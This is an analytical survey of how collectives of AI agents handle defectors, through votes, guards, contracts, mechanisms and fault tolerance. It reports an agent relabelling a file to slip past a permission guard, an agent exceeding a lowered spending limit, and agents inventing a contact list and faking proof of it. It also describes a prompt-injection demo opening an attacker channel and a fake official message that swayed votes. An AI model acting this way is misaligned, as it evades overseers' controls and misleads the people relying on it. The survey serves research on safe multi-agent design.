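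In one simulation, agents did vote on removing an offender. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) put ten agents in a virtual town for 15 days, where they could pass laws, punish members or delete them with 70% of the vote. alphai.cz (2026) describes a proposal to remove Mira, one of two agents the press had nicknamed an "AI Bonnie and Clyde". Mira voted for its own removal, so the episode shows little about expelling a defector that wants to stay.

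### A reserve instead of expulsion

Rehm also tried three changes to the game under fatal scarcity. The last column is the number of agents still alive after twelve rounds, with zero for runs that ended early.

| Change | Success | Average survivors, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 0.45 |
| Extended reasoning before proposing and voting | 27.5% | 0.82 |
| One agent can pass laws alone | 15.0% | 0.47 |
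| Treasury starts with 100 tons | 27.5% | 1.40 |

Extended reasoning and the treasury had the same success rate. All eleven groups that succeeded with extended reasoning had removed members, while ten of the eleven that succeeded with the treasury kept all five members. With the treasury, agents also stopped proposing removals almost entirely.

The treasury could cover the final shortfall of 7 tons a round for 14 rounds, which is longer than the game. Even so, 29 of the 40 groups failed. They had to pass a law before they could use the treasury, and it didn't stop them from overfishing. All the successes came from three of the eight models.

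Letting one agent pass laws alone helped less, and the improvement could be due to chance. Although these rulers didn't need a vote, they passed slightly fewer laws than the voting groups.

Some laws failed because of mistakes that the test had missed. One group passed a law to top up poor members' savings, but the law's code didn't take the fish out of the treasury. The software cancels any payment that creates fish from nothing, so the law could never have helped anyone. It had passed the test because no member was poor enough at the time to trigger a payment. A platform could catch such mistakes by also testing each law on a simulated crisis. This would also show voters whom a delayed removal might affect.

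A reserve can also help a collective tolerate defectors for a time. In the earlier example, two defectors taking 15 tons each and three honest agents taking 7 each exceeded the lake's safe catch by one ton. With 12 tons in reserve, the honest agents could together catch one ton less each month for a year and draw on the reserve instead. But if the defectors respond by taking more, the reserve only replaces what they overfish, and the collective will still have to restrain or expel them.

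### Elected leaders

Agents can elect a leader instead of voting on each law. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a version of the GovSim fishery in which the fish multiplied by a random factor between 1 and 3. A typical group had eight agents, four of them candidates whose instructions ranged from altruistic to competitive. Before each of six rounds, the candidates published plans and the other four agents voted. The winner led the discussion and reported on the catch but couldn't punish anyone, and each agent still chose its own catch.

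Across 640 simulations with three models, groups with elected leaders survived 128.6% longer than leaderless groups and caught 55.4% more fish. They also survived 35.5% longer than groups with a fixed leader, but that average includes some very bad leaders. These are some of the results for GPT-4o:

| Leadership | Rounds survived, of 6 | Groups that lasted all six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 0% |
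| Fixed leader, competitive | 1.1 | 0% |
| Fixed leader, concerned for the group | 5.8 | 90% |
| Elected, average of all candidate mixes | 4.5 | 63% |
| Elected, mostly selfish candidates | 3.9 | 50% |
| Elected, mostly selfish candidates with permission to lie | 1.8 | 10% |

Groups with a good permanent leader did better than groups that held elections, but elections protected groups from being stuck with a bad leader. Some of the gain from elections over leaderless groups may also have come from the candidates, because those instructed to care about the group took small catches whether or not they won, and the leaderless groups had no such members.

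Allowing lies removed the benefit of elections when most candidates were selfish, even though the candidates could not vote. Candidates who lost also remained part of the discussion. In groups with one candidate of each type, Faulkner and colleagues found no significant difference in how often other agents mentioned or called on the competitive candidate and the one concerned for the group.

### When defectors vote

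If defectors can vote, they can try to take control of the rules, for instance by repealing penalties or expelling the agents that report them. A higher voting threshold helps protect honest members from expulsion, but it also makes defectors harder to remove.

Suppose a collective has ten members, and everyone except the accused votes on an expulsion. A simple majority requires five of the nine votes. Honest members can expel a defector if there are no more than five defectors, but five defectors can also expel an honest member. A 70% threshold requires seven votes. Seven defectors would have to work together to expel an honest member, but four could block the expulsion of any one of them.

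High voting thresholds may be especially hard to reach in mixed groups. In one of Akkil and colleagues' towns, ten Claude agents cast 98% of their votes in favour of proposals. In the town that mixed four companies' models, the share was about 55%. Only agents present at the town hall could vote, which might let a few defectors pass a law while the others were elsewhere. A minimum attendance requirement would prevent that.

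Defectors can win votes by deception as well as by numbers. Rehm searched for a message that would persuade one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, to remove a member from a lake with plenty of fish. The most effective was a fake official correction saying that the lake was failing and that the member had agreed to leave and would be looked after. Approval rose from 3 votes in 40 to 37. A platform could reduce this risk by putting verified figures on the ballot and marking official messages so that members can't imitate them.

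An owner can also change how its agents vote by changing their instructions. Under fatal scarcity, agents accepted their own removal 34% of the time. The rate was 91% with a note about duty to the community that also promised sacrifice would be rewarded, and 2.5% with a note telling them to put their own survival first.

Owners can also gain votes by copying agents. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, simulated a market with 16 providers and 8 customers, and copied each provider's planning software once. The market has 40 members if each copy counts as a new participant, but 24 if it only adds capacity to the original. With one vote per member, counting copies as participants would raise the providers' share of votes from 67% to 80%, even though the work done was the same in both cases. One vote per operator would prevent this, provided the platform can identify operators.

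### Rules beyond the vote

Some rules should not be open to change by majority vote. In Rehm's simulation, no vote can create fish, overdraw the treasury or remove the last agent. A law also cannot set a catch limit that leaves a member with less than the 7 tons it needs, counting its savings. This stops a majority from starving a member through catch limits, but it can still expel that member.

A collective could close this gap by having members vote in advance on which offences lead to expulsion and having impartial judges decide each case on the evidence. Rehm's agents were most willing to approve removals that lay in the future and named nobody, as removals would when members voted on such a rule. However, the removals they considered were triggered by a shortage of fish rather than by rule-breaking.

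These protections do little if an ordinary majority can repeal them just before an expulsion. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes dividing power between separate bodies in an economy of AI agents, but Rehm notes that it reports no completed evaluation. A simpler safeguard is to require a larger majority to change the expulsion procedure or the right to vote, and to delay any such change until pending cases are over.

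Protecting too many rules would make bad ones hard to repair, as with the fixed rules in Niranjani and colleagues' experiment. It therefore makes sense to protect only the rules on who may vote, how a member can be expelled and what a majority can't take away. Catch limits and fines should stay open to ordinary votes, because members will need to adjust them most often, as conditions change or defectors find loopholes.

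## Designs that aim to rule out defection

No agent in Rehm's simulation could create fish from nothing, so the ban on doing so needed no monitor, penalty or court. Designers who take the elimination approach try to achieve the same for defection in general. They make forbidden actions impossible, train agents not to attempt them, or set the payoffs so that agents never gain by defecting. If this worked completely, a collective would not need most of the institutions described so far.

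### Making forbidden actions impossible

Regimentation means building a system so that agents can't carry out a forbidden action. On the lake, the program could cap each agent's catch at 10 tons. An agent that wanted 15 would get 10 whatever its motives, so the cap would stop a persistent defector or a saboteur as well as an opportunist.

Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz formalized this idea in a 1995 paper on "social laws" for artificial agents. A social law forbids certain actions in certain situations. In one of their examples, robots on a grid follow traffic rules that prevent collisions, so they don't have to negotiate each time they meet. The law must also let every agent reach its legitimate goals, which rules out solutions such as banning all movement. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding such a law is NP-complete in general, so no known method does it quickly for every large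 system. The designer must also know the agents' possible situations, actions and goals in advance.

They assumed that their robots would obey the law. "Electronic institutions", which researchers in Spain developed from the late 1990s, instead enforced rules in software. An early one was modelled on the fish auction in the Catalan town of Blanes. In later systems, each agent sent its messages through a program called a governor, which passed on only those that the rules allowed at that moment and would block, for example, a bid made after the auction closed.

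Permission systems similarly aim to rule out defection by limiting what today's AI agents can do. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes firms that confine customer-facing agents to narrow jobs, such as processing documents or answering queries from a handbook. A firm can list the tools and services an agent may use and limit how many helper agents it may start. When one agent delegates to another, it should pass on only the permissions the job requires.

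The system also has to check permissions at the right time. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a company authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checks its authority only when negotiations begin, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A second check just before the purchase would prevent the deal.

Narrow permissions make an agent less useful because they also rule out good solutions that nobody thought to allow, but wide permissions are hard to approve. Reid and colleagues report that many agent systems never get past the experimental phase, because risk assessors won't authorise behaviour they can't characterise in advance.

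#### A guard that trusts the wrong record

A guard also needs reliable information about what is forbidden. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this with an agent that holds a confidential file and needs a specialist to work on it. Using a specialist at another organisation is worth 10 points to the agent, while doing the work internally is worth between 2 and 10. The file may leave the organisation only with approval or after an authorised removal of its sensitive content. The agent can always get approval, which reduces the value of using the outside specialist to 9 points.

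Four models each played 96 scenarios under every arrangement. A quarter of the runs had a loophole in which an ordinary change, such as relabelling a file, could make its visible permission allow sharing even though the original restriction still applied. One guard checked the visible permission, while another checked the original restriction and any genuine approvals.

| Arrangement | Runs with a forbidden transfer, of 384 | Tasks completed within the rules |
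|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 | 86.5% |
| Short written rule | 27 | 90.9% |
| Detailed written rule | 0 | 95.1% |
| Detailed rule plus the file's original permission | 7 | 93.5% |
| Guard that checks the visible permission | 22 | 93.2% |
| Guard that checks the original restriction | 0 | 95.6% |

All 22 failures of the first guard came through the loophole. In one run, DeepSeek V3.2 noted that the current policy blocked the outside specialist, relabelled the file and then sent it. That model accounted for 18 of the 22 failures, and two of the four models never used the loophole. Abdullah X built the loophole on purpose and told the agents which record the guard checked, so the failure rate is weak evidence about other systems. But the guard failed even though it worked as designed, because agents could alter the record it relied on.

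The better guard blocked forbidden attempts in 51 runs. In 44 of them, the agent still finished the task properly, because a block left it free to try another route. Regimentation can therefore prevent violations without stopping the agent from finishing its task.

#### What a guard can't block

Regimentation works only where software can recognise a violation before it happens. This is easy when the rule is a catch limit of 10 tons. But in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' market, each production decision was lawful by itself and collusion was visible only as a pattern over several rounds, so a guard checking individual decisions would have had nothing to block. Where a rule requires judgement, a guard will make the same kinds of error as any other monitor, and each false positive will block an action that broke no rule.

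A perfectly enforced rule can also be the wrong rule. The 10-ton cap is safe only if the remaining fish double each month. If they increased by only 80%, the stock would collapse even if every agent obeyed the cap. Five agents each taking exactly 10 tons a month would reduce it from 100 tons to 90, 72 and then 40, too little for a fourth full harvest.

A guard covers only the actions that pass through it. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security company Zenity Labs planted instructions that made an agent open a new chat channel. The agent then accepted messages from an attacker's bot over that channel. Limiting an agent to an approved list of connections can prevent this, but only if the agent can't change the list.

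### Training every agent to comply

With the detailed written rule, Abdullah X's agents never attempted a forbidden transfer. Relying on well-trained agents is attractive mainly because they can follow rules that software can't check, and the collective doesn't need to check compliance. If every seller reliably obeyed an instruction not to mislead buyers, a market wouldn't need a definition of "misleading" precise enough for a guard to enforce.

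There were no violations in those 384 runs, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, and there were 7 violations when the instructions also included the file's original permission. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' market, a written ban on collusion made almost no difference on average. The rule about files may have worked better because it named the workarounds it didn't accept and listed allowed alternatives, one of which was worth nearly as much as breaking the rule.

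Designers could also make agents care about the group, which would cover situations that the rules do not. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) tested this by instructing some agents to maximise their own payoff and others to maximise the group's. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma with no contracts, the selfish agents reached 0% efficiency and the prosocial agents 99.5%. In a fishery based on GovSim, the most prosocial groups lasted about four months longer than the least prosocial.

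Huang and colleagues describe a prosocial agent as one that maximises

own payoff + λ × total payoff of the group

where λ is how much the agent cares about the total. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, both players earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and its partner 0. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 6λ and defecting 5 + 5λ, so cooperating is at least as good once λ reaches 2. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5λ and defecting 1 + 2λ, so a λ of only 1/3 is enough.

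An agent with a λ of 2 will therefore keep cooperating with a partner that always defects, earning 0 while the defector earns 5. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that even one defector can bring down a group of such agents. Every member has to be trained this way, which is realistic for a company that runs all its own agents but much less so for an open market.

A platform also can't assume that models arrive with this concern for others. Huang and colleagues estimated λ from how five models played without instructions and found it at or near zero for all but GPT-4o, an old model. Tewolde points out in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that participants in an open system won't all have received the same moral instruction. Reid and colleagues also expect an organisation whose agents hold back from a shared resource to lose out quickly to competitors whose agents don't.

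#### Good agents, bad results

A group can fail even if every agent means well. Abdullah X had four agents request shares of 100 units of computing capacity. When GPT-4.1 Mini agents pursued their own payoffs, they asked for what they needed and efficiency was 99.7%. When they pursued the group's total welfare, efficiency fell to 82.5%, because several agents at once based their requests on the whole system's demand, reasoning that a goal for the whole system justified this. Abdullah X noticed the result only after the main analysis, so it needs a dedicated test.

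Reid and colleagues describe a longer failure in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look it up, Claude created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

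Neither case involved an agent breaking a rule for its own gain, so better compliance training might not have helped. Testing agents one at a time can also miss such failures, because they arise between agents. Reid and colleagues recommend testing the whole system over many rounds and feeding it faults to see whether they spread.

### Contracts and mediators

Contracts and mediators can produce cooperation among agents that care only about themselves. Suppose the two players in the prisoner's dilemma sign a contract under which a lone defector pays its partner 2.5. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. Cooperating with a defector also earns 2.5, more than the 1 from mutual defection. Each player therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does, and the same is true for any payment above 2.

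A mediator is a program that plays for any agent that delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can read in advance. The plan is to cooperate if both agents delegate and to defect if only one does. If your partner has delegated, you earn 3 by delegating and at most 1 by playing for yourself. If your partner hasn't, delegating is the same as defecting, which is your best reply. So delegating is never the worse choice, and a defector can't exploit an agent that delegates.

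*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts and mediators with two other mechanisms, repetition and reputation. Under repetition, the same agents play each other for an unknown number of rounds. Under reputation, agents get a new partner each round and see a record of that partner's recent behaviour. An extended version of the record also covers the partner's former partners, and their partners in turn.

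They used four games:

- the prisoner's dilemma;
- a public-goods game for three players;
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns;
- the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and can gain by going slightly below the other.

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Each had instructions to maximise its own points. For contracts and mediators, every agent proposed a design and the group voted for one.

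The scores below are average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is what agents earn when all defect and 1 is what they earn when all cooperate. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to whichever models earned the most. They could not calculate these scores for reputation.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
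| Reputation, extended record | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts came closest to full cooperation in the mixed population. After users switched, contracts, mediators and repetition all came within 1% of it. Switching helped because it removed models that handled the mechanisms badly. GPT-4o, for example, often failed to delegate to a mediator even when that was clearly its best move. Switching also drove out GPT-4o when no mechanism was in place, but this was because it sometimes cooperated and the other models took advantage. Competition between models can strengthen cooperation or destroy it, depending on what the platform rewards.

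Tewolde suggests that contracts did well because they state the new incentives explicitly, whereas agents have to interpret a reputation. Tewolde also cautions that the ranking covers particular versions of each mechanism. The reputation systems gave agents no shared standard for judging a record. They also assigned partners at random, so agents could not drop bad partners, and dropping them had produced most of the benefit in Ren and colleagues' experiment.

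Tewolde and colleagues also proved that all these mechanisms except the shorter form of reputation can support full cooperation in which no agent gains by deviating at any point in the game. Repetition and extended reputation do this only if the chance of another round is high enough. But it is also stable for everyone to reject the contract and defect. An agent that intends to defect can refuse to sign, so a collective that wants contracts to bind everyone has to make signing a condition of entry.

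#### What a contract can't see

A contract can reward or punish only observable behavior. Huang and colleagues tested this by giving agents a second, hidden choice between high and low effort. The software enforcing the contracts could detect whether an agent had cooperated, but not how hard it had worked. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents told to be selfish then cooperated 82% of the time but scored only about 40% for efficiency, because many complied with the contract while choosing low effort. Agents not told to be selfish scored 87% for efficiency under the same conditions.

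Huang and colleagues also offer a proof that no realistic mechanism can remove this kind of loss. In the lake example, suppose the safe catch is 50 tons in good months and 40 in bad ones, and the contract must set one limit without information about which kind of month is coming. A limit of 50 allows overfishing in bad months, while a limit of 40 wastes 10 tons in good ones. However, the proof assumes that, in some situations, no available mechanism makes the best outcome stable for selfish agents. The loss follows almost immediately from that assumption, so the result describes the loss that incomplete contracts cause but doesn't establish how common such contracts are.

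Agents may also write poor contracts when good ones are possible. In Huang and colleagues' fishery with predictable regrowth, groups with enforced contracts gained less in total than groups with none, largely because their contracts set catch limits far too low. They renegotiated the contract in only 12% of the rounds when it was demonstrably inefficient. Selfish agents still tried to exceed the limit in 28% of rounds, and only the software stopped them.

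Contracts can also support cooperation that harms outsiders. Two sellers could agree that whichever cuts its price first must compensate the other, using the same mechanism that protects a fishery to sustain a cartel. Tewolde and colleagues warn about collusion for this reason. A platform that enforces its members' contracts needs to refuse harmful ones, which again requires recognising the harm in advance.

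### Making honesty the best policy

A contract's author needs to know roughly what each outcome is worth to the agents, and often only the agents know. If a platform gives spare computing time to whoever needs it most, every agent has a reason to exaggerate its need. In mechanism design, a branch of economics, researchers look for rules under which agents gain nothing by lying. A mechanism is incentive-compatible in the strongest sense if telling the truth is at least as good for each agent as any lie, whatever the others report.

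The standard example is the second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an hour of computing is worth 10 to an agent and the best rival bid is 7. If the agent bids 10, it wins, pays 7 and gains 3. Bidding 20 would give the same result, and bidding 6 would lose the hour. If the best rival bid is 12, an agent that bids 10 loses the auction and pays nothing, while one that bids 13 wins but pays 12, for a loss of 2. In general, an agent with value v facing a best rival bid of p gains v − p if it wins, so it benefits from winning only when v is above p. Bidding v ensures that it wins in those cases and never pays more than the hour is worth to it.

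This guarantee is powerful because the platform doesn't have to know anyone's value, investigate claims or punish liars. But it covers only what agents report. A winner could still use the hour to attack other members, so the collective needs other rules for conduct after the auction.

The guarantee also requires each agent to maximise its value minus the price and to act alone. An agent whose objective ignores costs can bid a million every time and take every hour. A saboteur can bid 9.90 for time it doesn't want, raising the honest winner's price from 7 to 9.90. If the agents with values of 10 and 7 have the same owner, the second can stay out of the auction so that the first pays less.

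Language models can break the assumption of pure self-interest without any such motive, so a designer who relies on it can mispredict their behaviour. Tewolde and colleagues found cases in which GPT-4o recognised the best action, then chose at random in order to "stay unpredictable". Okamoto and colleagues found a more welcome deviation, in which most of their models obeyed a costly regulation that carried no stated penalty.

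### Punishment without forgiveness

Agents that meet repeatedly can deter defection without an auctioneer or a contract by threatening to stop cooperating for good the first time another agent defects. Game theorists call this strategy "grim trigger", and Tewolde and colleagues' proof relies on strategies of this kind.

The threat works only if agents care enough about the future. Let w be the weight that an agent gives to the next round compared with the present one. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating forever is worth

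3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w)

Defecting brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth

5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w/(1 − w)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 3 ≥ 5(1 − w) + w, which simplifies to w ≥ 0.5. The weight w can also stand for the chance of another round, which Tewolde and colleagues set at 0.8 in their experiments. At that level, permanent cooperation would be worth 15 in this example and defection 9.

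With perfect information and no mistakes, no agent with a w above 0.5 has a reason to defect, so the punishment is never carried out. This works only if agents believe the threat. After a collapse, every agent earns 1 a round but could earn 3 if they all resumed cooperating, so they all have a reason to forgive. An agent that expects forgiveness won't be deterred.

Mistakes are a bigger problem. Suppose ten agents share a resource, each defects by accident in 1% of rounds, and any defection ends cooperation for the whole group. The chance that nobody defects in a given round is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, so the first defection comes after about ten rounds on average, and fewer than 1% of groups get through 50 rounds. Over 100 rounds, the agents would earn about 1.2 each per round instead of 3, although none chose to defect. A persistent defector would end cooperation in the first round.

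Mistakes also weaken the deterrent, since an agent that behaves well may lose the benefits of cooperation anyway. If s is the chance that nobody slips in a round, and the payoffs for the group are otherwise as before, the condition becomes roughly

w × s ≥ 0.5

For ten agents, w has to be at least 0.55, only slightly higher than without mistakes. These agents still have good reason to cooperate, but a mistake soon ends their cooperation. With 69 agents or more, s falls below 0.5, and even an agent that values the future as much as the present gains by defecting immediately.

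Permanently expelling the offender, instead of ending cooperation for everyone, avoids the sudden collapse but shrinks the group over time. With the same 1% error rate, fewer than four of the original ten agents would remain on average after 100 rounds. Pitt and colleagues' institution emptied in a similar way when it expelled members for a first offence.

Permanent punishment is more practical where accidents are rare and the evidence is exact. If each of the ten agents slipped in only 0.1% of rounds, cooperation would last about 100 rounds on average. Slashing on Ethereum meets both conditions, because the validator's digital signatures prove the offence and a correctly configured validator doesn't commit it. Few rules for language-model agents are that easy to follow or check.

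## Tolerating defectors or eliminating them: costs and limits

A collective that wants no defection at all has to spend resources on guards and inspections, and it loses whatever useful actions the guards block by mistake. Each further violation also tends to take more resources to prevent than the one before. In *Crime and Punishment*, which first appeared in 1968, the economist Gary Becker (1974) therefore argued that a society should permit the number of offences that minimises its total loss, counting both the harm from offences and the cost of catching, convicting and punishing offenders.

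George Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, similarly described the goal of enforcement as the degree of compliance that a society thinks it can afford. Becker subtracted the offender's gain from the harm, while Stigler doubted that society puts any positive value on what somebody gets out of arson. On the lake, Becker's method would count the defector's extra 5 tons as part of the total catch, and Stigler's would leave them out. The case for tolerance doesn't depend on who was right. Kaplow (1989), in *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, concluded that deterring everyone often costs more than it is worth, even for acts that society would like to deter entirely, such as tax evasion.

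### When a hard block is worth its price

Suppose a collective suffers v violations a month. Each does 50 units of harm, and holding the number down to v costs 200/v in enforcement, so halving the violations doubles the bill. The total monthly cost is

50v + 200/v

The total cost is lowest at two violations a month, where it is 200, compared with 250 at either one or four. At the minimum, a slight increase in violations would add as much harm as it saves in enforcement (50 = 200/v², where v is the number of violations a month). Eliminating violations through enforcement alone would take an unlimited budget.

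If each violation does 5,000 units of harm instead, the collective should enforce the rule much harder, but the best number of violations is still above zero. The table compares both cases with a hard block that costs 600 a month and stops every violation.

| | Harm of 50 each | Harm of 5,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest number of violations a month | 2 | 0.2 |
| Harm | 100 | 1,000 |
| Enforcement | 100 | 1,000 |
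| Total without the block | 200 | 2,000 |
| Total with the block | 600 | 600 |

The block costs three times what it is worth in the first case but is well worth buying in the second. If each violation does harm h, the lowest total cost without a block is 2√(200h), which reaches the block's price of 600 when h is 450. The collective should buy the block if h is higher than that.

Real blocks let some violations through, as the guard did when it accepted a relabelled file. In the 5,000-unit case, letting through 0.28 violations a month adds 1,400 units of harm to the 600 for the block itself, which makes the block no better than ordinary enforcement. The 600 also has to include the value of the good actions that the block prevents, which are hard to count because they never happen.

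Averages like these make sense only if the collective survives each violation. Suppose a single violation would destroy it, for example by wiping the only copy of its records. If violations occur at random and average 0.2 a month, the collective has only a 9% chance of getting through a year without one. No fine can restore the records, so prevention is better wherever it is possible, even if it takes a lot of resources.

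Punishing every offence with the harshest penalty, in order to get the same result with fewer resources, can encourage worse offences. Stigler gives the example of a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 and so might as well take $5,000. Similarly, an agent that faces expulsion for landing one ton over its quota has no reason to stop at one ton. Stigler adds that enforcers could catch most guilty people if nobody limited how many innocent people they convicted, so a collective with a very low violation rate may be punishing many innocent agents.

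### Systems that expect faulty members

Computer engineers face the same choice with machines that break down or fall under an attacker's control. They can try to make every machine reliable, or build a system that gives correct results even when some machines don't. The second approach is called Byzantine fault tolerance.

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), generals surrounding a city must agree on a plan, but they can communicate only by messenger and some are traitors. The paper proves that with ordinary spoken messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total.

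With only three generals, a loyal one can't always tell which of the others is a traitor. Suppose a commander sends orders to B and C, who then compare notes. B has an order to attack, but C reports an order to retreat. Either C is lying, or the commander is a traitor who sent different orders. B sees the same messages in both cases, so B can't tell which general to believe. A fourth general would provide another report to break the tie.

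Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, turned the idea into a working file system that was only 3% slower than a standard one. Several computers each hold a copy of the files and carry out the same requests. Let n be the number of computers and f the largest number that may be faulty. The faulty ones might never reply, so the system has to act once it has n − f replies. But the silent computers might just be slow, in which case f of the replies it has could be false. The honest replies, at least n − 2f of them, must still outnumber the false ones, so

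n − 2f > f, or n > 3f

A system of ten computers can therefore tolerate three faulty ones. It doesn't need to identify which three are faulty or why, so it would work equally well against a broken machine, a persistent defector or a saboteur.

Castro and Liskov's method for tolerating faulty computers offers limited protection. It requires computers that always produce the same output from the same input, but two honest language models may word the same answer differently. It also multiplies the work, because guarding against one bad agent takes at least four agents doing the same job. And it guarantees only that the honest members agree, so it doesn't stop a faulty computer from leaking the files it holds.

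### When the members share a model

Castro and Liskov assumed that computers fail independently. To make that assumption realistic, they advised giving each computer different software, a different password and a different administrator. But AI agents often run on the same model. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) calls the independence assumption unsafe for language models that check one another's work, because a shared model, prompt or set of reference documents can make them all fail in the same way.

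A Byzantine system of ten agents fails if four or more are faulty at once. The table shows how often that happens if each agent is faulty 10% of the time, all agents running the same model fail together, and different models fail independently.

| Models behind the ten agents | Chance that four or more are faulty |
|---|---|
| Ten models, one agent each | 1.3% |
| Four models, running 3, 3, 2 and 2 agents | 5.2% |
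| One model | 10% |
| Two models, five agents each | 19% |

If one model runs all ten agents, the other nine add no protection against a fault in that model. Splitting the agents evenly between two models is even worse, because a fault in either model disables five agents and leaves too few for the seven votes that agreement requires. That failure would at least be detectable, whereas ten agents with the same fault would agree on the wrong answer. Diversity helps only if no single model runs more than three of the ten agents.

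Different models also share some of their faults. Suppose half of each agent's 10% fault rate comes from a common cause that affects all ten. The chance that four or more fail at once is then about 5%, four times what it would be if the agents failed independently.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If the questions had four options, random wrong answers would match a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

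*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. These figures probably overstate the models' lack of independence. The study measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction, even if they reasoned independently. Still, a platform that mixes three companies' models shouldn't assume it has three independent opinions.

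*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports much more encouraging results. Its language-model agents were sceptical of erroneous messages, and a voting system that weighted them by confidence performed well even when 85.7% of the agents were faulty. The one-third limit still holds for the worst case, where agents have only each other's reports to rely on. An agent can check a sum without a majority, but it needs one to settle which of two bids arrived first.

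### Whether tolerated defection spreads

An agent might start breaking rules because another agent does, whereas a working computer doesn't become faulty because its neighbour did. If defection spreads this way, the harm from tolerating one defector includes the harm done by every agent that follows it.

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, placed five persistent defectors among 99 ordinary agents in a network. Each agent played five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours, of whom it had about six on average, using the same payoffs as earlier. Agents could recognise their opponents, and the ordinary ones kept private notes. The defectors lowered cooperation from 95.4% of moves to 83.0% among agents running on GPT-5.5, and from 77.9% to 65.4% among those running on GLM-4.7.

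Much of this fall comes directly from the defectors' games with their neighbours rather than from contagion. The five defectors make about 4.8% of all moves, and their neighbours' moves against them make up another 4.8%. In sample games that Chen and colleagues describe, most of these neighbours cooperated once and then retaliated. If all the neighbours did this and no other behaviour changed, cooperation with GPT-5.5 would be about 87%. The remaining four points of the fall probably come from ordinary agents defecting against each other. For GLM-4.7, the same calculation leaves six points.

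The agents' notes suggest how the damage spread. Some agents named the culprit and resolved to defect only against that agent. Others drew a general lesson, such as "Cooperation feels unsafe due to the high risk of exploitation", which they might apply to honest neighbours too. A platform could limit this by identifying defectors, so that agents have less reason to distrust everyone.

These results give a rough idea of how much the spread of defection matters for the cost model. With GPT-5.5, each defection by one of the five was accompanied by about 1.6 extra defections by other agents, a little under half of them retaliation against the five. If a violation that does 50 units of harm leads to 1.6 more like it, the total harm is 130. The lowest total cost then rises from 200 to about 320, still well below the 600 for a hard block. Each violation would have to lead to eight others before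 the block became the lowest-cost option. But five rounds is a short time, and the gap between the groups with and without defectors showed no sign of closing.

Opinions moved further than behaviour did. In a simulated election, Chen and colleagues had five extremists campaign for an outsider and spread claims of fraud. With three of the four models, average views moved 2.8 to 2.9 points towards the extremists' on a scale from 1 to 7. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the shift was 2.5 points in the first round but only 0.9 by the fifth, so whether a disturbance lasts can depend on the model.

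In a simulated financial crisis, opinion shifted by 2.80 points with one extremist among 104 agents and by 2.83 points with ten. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that a single extremist can produce nearly the whole shift. But the discussion itself may have moved opinion more than the extremists did. The study measured the shifts against a survey taken before any interaction and had no group that discussed the crisis without an extremist.

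#### Steadfast cooperators

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested whether good examples, and not only bad ones, can spread in groups of five agents. Every pair in a group played the prisoner's dilemma in matches of ten rounds. In some groups, two of the five agents were told to keep cooperating, punish a defection only briefly and not take advantage of the final rounds. No agent could recognise a partner from an earlier match.

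Steadfast cooperators raised the other three agents' cooperation by 9 percentage points among reasoning models but lowered it by 10 points among models without extended reasoning.

| Model | Change in the other agents' cooperation, in points |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | +14.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B (reasoning) | +11.8 |
| Olmo-3 7B (reasoning) | +0.9 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −8.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −11.5 |

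All five models are small, and the difference between the types is based on three models of one type and two of the other. The steadfast agents also cooperated less in mixed groups than in groups where all five agents had the same instructions. The drop ranged from 3.5 points for Qwen to 23.5 for Gemma. A collective therefore can't rely on a few loyal members to keep the others cooperating.

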